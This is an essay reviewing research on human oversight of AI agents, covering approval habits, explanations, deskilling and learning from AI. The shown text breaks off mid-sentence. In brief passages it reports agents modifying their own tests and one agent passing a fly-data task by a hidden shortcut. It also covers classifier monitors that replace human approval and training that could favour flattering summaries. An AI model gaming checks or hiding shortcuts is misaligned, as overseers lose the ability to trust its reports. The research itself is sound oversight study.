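The largest comparison with older AI systems is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. The average hides large differences:

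| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose between set options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something open-ended | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the first two rows with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement and when to trust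 the AI's.

Combining human and AI judgments could have improved accuracy substantially in both tasks. If the errors of the people and the AI were independent, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). The bird-watchers achieved most of the possible improvement. The people judging hotel reviews often chose the wrong answer when either their own judgment or the AI's was correct.

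Overseers usually choose between set options, such as approving or rejecting, and they increasingly supervise systems that outperform them. Human-AI pairs did badly in both situations. The experiments measured accuracy, not the ability to stop a rare disaster, but a company can't assume that adding a person will make a strong system's decisions more accurate.

Newer syntheses don't clearly show that the problem is going away. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that pairs were improving. But Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall in their 2026 update on generative AI, which used almost entirely different studies. Because those studies had to pass peer review first, many of them tested models that are now out of date.

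In the update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show an effect. The newer finding is stronger but still exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. For the folder request, a program might list every file that has no copy elsewhere, and the overseer would then decide whether the company needs those files.

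### What people say about their own thinking

Experiments with puzzles last about an hour and may not resemble ordinary work. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. People who had more confidence in the AI said they had done less critical thinking, as Margondai and colleagues report.

This fits the experiments, but people were describing their own thinking afterwards. The survey can't show whether they missed any errors, or whether they would have caught more by thinking harder. It also can't show that confidence caused the drop in effort, because people may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little critical thought. The survey didn't follow people over time either, so it can't show whether their ability to think critically had changed.

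People are often wrong about how AI affects their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experienced software developers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they had taken 19% longer. Someone who doesn't notice that a task took longer may also not notice that they skipped a check. Surveys are therefore better evidence of people's habits and reasons than of how well they judge.

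### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent's advice usually comes as a request to act, and users soon look for ways to see fewer requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users of its coding agent have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so at least some of them have moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

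Users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to perform a particular action. Part of the gap may arise because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. But a plan also describes the work in terms that the user can judge, while they may learn very little from the wording of a shell command.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who are careful with an agent's code aren't necessarily careful with its actions. Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code may not reveal a harmful action. An agent could read a file of passwords or delete a database, then deliver a good program.

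Knowing about the dangers of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't review the remaining requests more closely. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people may differ in what they count as close review.

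Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets. Perhaps careful people simply do both, but a diff also gives a person something definite to look at, as the list of files in archive_2 does. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, in the summer of 2025. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into instructions and planning beforehand and review afterwards, and they used several shortcuts to decide when they had checked enough.

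One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did. A developer who reads the plan but not the steps said, "I don't care what it does in between." But a plan only describes intentions. The agent may depart from it when a tool fails or a file isn't in the expected place, and an overseer who approved a plan to "remove duplicate files" has not approved deleting invoices. Planning is still useful. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who specify both what a feature should do and what it should not, and who have several agents draft a plan so that disagreements between the drafts expose gaps.

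Many of the developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Test results are quick to read and, unlike a summary, they come from running the program. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that agents may modify their own tests. One developer in the interviews thought people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. People would then have to judge what to test, much as mathematicians who rely on a computer-checked proof have to judge the statement it proves.

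Developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to limited time rather than laziness, since reviewing everything would cancel the benefit of using an agent.

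An agent can also get the right result in the wrong way. Passi and Singh observed a laboratory testing agents on data about fruit flies. One task was to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. Researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

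Reading the full record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the names of two cities in answer to a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Anthropic has responded by having a classifier, instead of the user, check each action by default. The agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, the company found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is consistent with the company's experiment on planted commands. The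 evidence so far suggests that replacing the human overseer with the classifier is an improvement for routine actions, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Why explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

Having the assistant give reasons is a natural remedy, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. Instead of "Safe: duplicate files", the assistant could say "Safe: these files have the same names and sizes as files in archive_1". This sounds more convincing even if the files have different contents and so aren't duplicates.

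Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation usually gives reasons for the answer the system has already given. If people can't easily check those reasons, they may take the fact that there are reasons as a sign of competence, but the reasons for a wrong answer can be as fluent as those for a right one.

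This can improve a pair's score while making the person a worse overseer. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer accepts 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Since rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question produces the right one, the pair gets

68 + 10 = 78

questions right. Now suppose explanations raise acceptance by 10 percentage points across the board, to 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The pair gets

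76 + 8 = 84

right. The total has gone up by six, but the reviewer now catches only 8 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10, and is no better at telling good advice from bad.

This may help explain why the two meta-analyses differ. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations. Accepting more of the AI's answers would improve people's results whenever the AI is better than they are, even if they became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

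People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right, and the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials. When people received explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, pairs performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the data are also compatible with a small loss.

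No study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Feedback may not be enough, though, since people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment still followed wrong answers despite getting feedback after every puzzle. Overseers also tend to get their feedback late, as with the lost backups.

### Designs that make people judge for themselves

Several research groups have tried to get people to think about machine advice before accepting it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested features meant to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The 199 participants chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions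 than ordinary explanations did.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Such people may already be the least likely to surrender their judgment, so forcing functions may give the least help to the overseers who need it most. Users can also get around a feature they dislike, as the popularity of "don't ask again" suggests.

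Answering first can also make people less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They seem to have anchored on their own answers. This may be worthwhile where missing an AI error is much worse than raising a false alarm, but it is not the same as being better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The provisional answers are still useful to an employer as a record of what each person can do without the tool.

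An assistant can also ask a question and leave the verdict to the person. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 204 people judged whether a claim followed from the reason given for it. They were better at spotting bad arguments when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong. An assistant could do the same by asking, "Does anyone need the 31 files here that have no copy elsewhere?" This question is useful only because the assistant has found the right problem. If the assistant asked whether the folder's name was still accurate, the overseer might think carefully and still delete the invoices.

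*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps a person make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A faithful, easy-to-follow account of how the system reasoned may still leave the reader no better able to tell whether the conclusion is true. Fok and Weld also think that most decisions don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, nobody can quickly confirm a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan in ten years.

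Overseers can often verify a verdict on an action such as deleting a folder. The assistant could link its verdict to a comparison of the two folders that marks every file without an exact match. The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed used a similar aid to check an agent's analysis of how flies walk. A researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. Flies move these legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and a glance at the plot can reveal an error. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one frame, which can happen if the agent moves between a programming language that numbers frames from zero and one that numbers them from one.

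Even an easy check takes time, so designers have to choose where to require one. If an overseer handles 200 requests a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking everything takes 100 minutes. If only 10 of the requests would delete something outside the agent's own working folder, checking those takes five minutes. Passi and Singh recommend adding deliberate friction like this at points where a person can still inspect and redirect the work. A fixed rule about folders is a safer way to choose those points than the assistant's own estimate of risk, because the assistant wrongly classed archive_2 as safe.

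Limiting some risks doesn't require well-timed judgement. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses the developers wanted agents whose actions have firm limits, are easy to observe or can be undone. The company could have its agent move unwanted folders to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. An overseer who approved the request for archive_2 too quickly could then recover the invoices if someone noticed within 30 days that they were missing.

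## How an overseer's own skill fades

An overseer has to know something about the work to notice that the invoices are missing. An overseer who used to file invoices by hand would probably know that archive_2 held them. One who has left the filing to the agent for two years may have forgotten, and a newcomer who has never filed an invoice may not know that the invoices should be there.

### Bainbridge's ironies

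The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who automate a plant leave its operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But operators maintain the skills for taking over by running the plant, and the machine now runs it.

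An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. It then becomes hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

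Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argues that people can retrieve what they know only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from a machine at once has no time to do this.

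These problems may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day, monitored by people who had once run them by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Developers' reports suggest that AI reduces some kinds of practice more than others. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compares developers' ratings of 26 activities and experiences of programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported less searching of documentation, less stepping through code to see what it does, and less talking through problems with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. However, they reported practically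 no change in finding and fixing bugs or in solving hard problems independently. If those reports are right, developers still do the difficult work but get less of the everyday contact with code that prepares them for it.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling happens to people who once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the result of many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title term for novices who never develop the skill.

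An employer can detect deskilling by comparing people with their own earlier results, and can in principle reverse it by restoring the practice they lost. Someone who never learned the skill has no better earlier results to compare with. On the four scores described earlier, that person scores poorly alone both before and after a period with the tool, so the harm is visible only in comparison with a similar person who learned without it.

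Good work can also hide weak skills. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Chatbot users who knew more about web programming built better websites than those who knew less, but among agent users, novices did as well as the more knowledgeable students.

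The students answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a piece of it was for or what would happen if it changed. Students who knew more scored higher. Grading only the agent users' websites would not have revealed this difference between them. As a group, the agent users scored much lower than the chatbot users.

Companies often start by automating the tasks that beginners learn from. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if agents take all the routine work, junior staff will miss the experience they need to develop judgement. They could then delegate tasks without being able to judge the results.

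### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots were among the first professionals to spend most of their working time supervising a machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even when they said they rarely practised.

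The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on.

Casner and colleagues couldn't show that the pilots had lost skill, because they had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Manual skill may also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely by hand than short-haul pilots. But if thinking skills do fade first, that is a problem for overseers, who need those skills to keep track of what a system is doing and recognise when it has failed.

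### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval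 for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations with and without AI in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

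The results *with* AI also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. If the doctors had only lost unaided skill, a useful program should have kept the aided rate at or above the old one. The drop could be due to chance, but a change in the patients or the workload would explain it at least as well as deskilling.

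Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these trials would exaggerate the benefit if the doctors in them had grown worse at working without AI. They also acknowledge that chance may have enlarged the fall in detection rates, since rates fell furthest at the clinics where they started highest, and unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

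A Norwegian trial followed doctors after the AI had gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
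| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that gives final rates of about 23% to 31%, so the true rate could have fallen by five points, nearly as much as in Poland. The experienced doctors also found no more with the program than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

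Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case the Polish doctors would have picked up a habit of waiting for the program's marks, which is easier to fix than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may also be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues, in a reply printed with the letter, say their study offers hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

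Some evidence even suggests that doctors learn from working with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better independent colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but their study used existing records and covered only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study a reassuring signal. But three years of experience could have improved the doctors' detection and hidden a loss caused by the AI.

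### Programmers learning something new

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could use a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

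The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin give as a 17% difference. The group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. An overseer who checks an agent's code needs debugging skill more than the ability to write code quickly.

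Anthropic, where the research took place, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. The results concern learning a new tool, which experienced people also have to do, so they don't show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

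| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
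| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored well might have done so with any approach. Still, people who used the chatbot to find their errors scored lowest, even though they spent the most time on the tasks.

The quiz came straight after the session, so it can't show what people would have remembered a month later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI and tried to recall their code on two occasions. The first time, 85% of the unaided students could accurately recall a line, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. At the later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the unaided students. Forgetting a line is a smaller problem than being unable to judge it, but people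 who remember nothing of their code will have to work it out from scratch when it fails.

Unaided skill is hard to measure because people may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer who tests overseers remotely may also need to check recordings.

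### School students with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. After a maths lesson, the students practised with their notes and textbooks alone, with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor had instructions to give hints rather than answers, along with advice from teachers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

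In practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the tutor group about 68 and 30.

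Users of the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer. They learned less from the practice than their classmates but didn't think they had learned less, though they hadn't lost any maths they already knew. The tutor prevented this harm. Students who used it did far better in practice, but not clearly better in the exam. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot often made mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between them came from giving hints.

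Using AI may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but they then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Someone who gives up may still have the skill, so part of the drop in unaided scores may reflect lost patience. Even so, an overseer who gives up early will miss errors that take longer to find.

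### What the brain study can and can't show

One study of essay writing has received far more attention than its evidence justifies. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

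Weaker connectivity during a task isn't damage, since someone who multiplies with a calculator presumably also does less mental work than someone who multiplies on paper. To show that the effect lasts, researchers have to take the tool away. Kosmyna and colleagues did this only in a fourth session, and just 18 people came back for it. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and they showed weaker connectivity than people who had written alone from the start. But the comparison group had already practised writing unaided under these conditions three times, so the former ChatGPT users' lack of practice could explain the difference without any harm from ChatGPT.

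In a *Comment* on the study (2026), Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticise its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. The finding about quotations is easier to interpret, and it is consistent with the programming students' poor memory for their code. The evidence from the fourth session is too weak to support the claim that using AI reduces a person's ability to think.

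### Workers who kept their gains

People sometimes keep what they gain from an AI tool. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled conversations faster than before they got it, so they had internalised part of what it did.

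The outages were short, and faster conversations don't prove that workers had become better at spotting bad suggestions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that AI help weakens people. The job may explain the result, because the workers still conducted every conversation, saw many examples of good replies, and found out quickly whether a reply had solved the customer's problem. The students who asked for answers, by contrast, skipped the step that the exam tested.

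Gains from AI can also vanish without any loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wiles and colleagues, who compare AI to an "exoskeleton". It helped non-technical consultants with data science, but they couldn't perform as well without it. The consultants were no worse off than before, but putting them in charge of checking an AI's data science would have been a mistake.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

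Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and they argue that extended use of AI weakens all three. As an agent improves, its user has to step in less often and is less ready to do so when needed.

They add that the damage could spread to the agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired or out-of-practice overseer may approve any plan that reads well. If developers count such approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which give the next overseer less information and are even harder to judge.

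Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and the evidence for its links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who use AI practise some skills less | Developers report this, but only about certain activities |
| With less practice, they do worse unaided | Randomised experiments support this for learners, while results for experts conflict |
| Overseers with weaker skills catch fewer of an agent's errors | Plausible, but none of these studies followed overseers over months |
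| Careless approvals enter the training data | Developers do train on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how much of it is careless |
| Training on those approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Untested, though people are known to prefer and trust models that flatter them |

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, probably because they were losing concentration, which a break might restore. This finding therefore doesn't fill the gap in the third row.

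The slogan also goes further than the evidence because the programmers, students and doctors were doing a task with help, not supervising an agent. An overseer who regularly opens the list of files, predicts what the agent will do and checks whether the prediction was right is practising oversight. Approving requests without looking provides no such practice. A safer claim is that approval without judgement is likely to erode the overseer's skill.

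Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also cite the brain study and people's own reports of mental decline. The difference between searching and authorising is a good reason to expect slower adaptation but, for the reasons above, the brain study adds little.

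Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned systems won't make human oversight unnecessary, because current rules still rely on it and training on users' preferences can't replace it if users prefer fluent answers that discourage doubt. They also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people. That would weaken the loop, since careless human approvals would influence training less, but so would careful human corrections.

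### When a lost skill doesn't matter

Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots, which people trust even though these tools have changed what their users practise. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. The comparison raises the question of why people should keep a skill that a reliable tool has made unnecessary.

Often there is no need to. Suppose an AI checker looks for 10,000 errors a year and misses a share *m* of them. A reviewer then catches a share *s* of the misses. The number that get past both is

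10,000 × *m* × (1 − *s*).

If the checker misses 20% of 10,000 errors a year, it leaves 2,000 for the reviewer. A reviewer who catches 60% of these lets 800 through, and one whose skill has faded to 50% lets 1,000 through, which is 200 more errors a year. If the checker misses only one error in 10,000, the same loss of skill lets through one extra error every ten years. Paying people to stay in practice would then be a waste unless that one error could be disastrous.

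Besides being reliable, a calculator does the same thing every time, a second calculator can easily expose its errors, and the sum can usually wait if the battery dies. A tool like this can safely take over a skill. An emergency in flight can't wait, so Bainbridge wanted aircraft operators to keep practising for one. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control.

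The argument fails when people need the lost skill to find out whether the tool is reliable. In the example, the company can't observe *m* directly. It knows only about the 8,000 errors the checker caught and the misses the reviewer found. A reviewer who catches 60% of the misses finds 1,200, so the company's records show that the checker missed 1,200 of 9,200 known errors, or 13%. When the reviewer's skill fades to 50%, the records show 1,000 of 9,000, or 11%. The checker seems to have improved, though it still misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer lost the skill altogether, the records would show no misses.

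A company could therefore decide that its reviewers no longer need their skill *because* they have lost it. Bainbridge saw a related difficulty when people install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough. She argues that a human who must then judge which of the computer's decisions to accept has "an impossible task".

The company can avoid the false improvement by measuring the checker without relying on the reviewer. It could plant errors, or compare the checker's results with later outcomes, such as whether a customer paid. But planted errors test the checker only on errors that someone thought of. To make them realistic, the company needs a person who knows the work well enough to invent mistakes that the checker might miss.

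## Building the overseer's own capability

Approving requests doesn't teach people to invent realistic mistakes. An employer who wants overseers with that skill has to decide what to teach and how they should practise, then check months later whether they can still do it.

### Concepts instead of answers

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, distinguish two ways to use a computer. In cognitive outsourcing, a person asks a question and takes the answer. In cognitive transformation, which is the same as internalisation, a person learns new concepts and operations from the tool and keeps thinking with them, as people do with maps and algebra.

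Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts describes each letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. The user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones, and the tool averages the numbers for each group and subtracts:

bolding vector = average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts.

Adding a little of this vector to any font makes it bolder. In a capital A, the network lowers the crossbar to keep the hole open, as professional designers do to keep the letter legible. A crude program would thicken every line and fill in the hole. A beginner who experiments with the tool may notice the lowered crossbar and do the same on paper.

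Carter and Nielsen concede that the rule is only implicit in the model, and they didn't test whether users learn it. The method can also teach users something false. In some models of faces, adding a "smile" vector makes a face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. An overseer who learns from an AI tool could absorb its errors in the same way, so any test of that learning needs a standard that doesn't come from the tool.

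### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a good place to test internalisation because programs play far better than people, and people's play is easy to measure. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and teach them to four leading grandmasters. They worked in four steps:

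1. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, *z*. When it plans, it prefers one line of play to others. The researchers looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gives positions in the preferred line a higher score than positions in a rejected one (*v*·*z*⁺ > *v*·*z*⁻). Each such vector is a candidate concept.
2. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program that lacked it.
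3. They also required it to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games.
4. They found positions that strongly express the concept and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw four puzzles per concept at each stage, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

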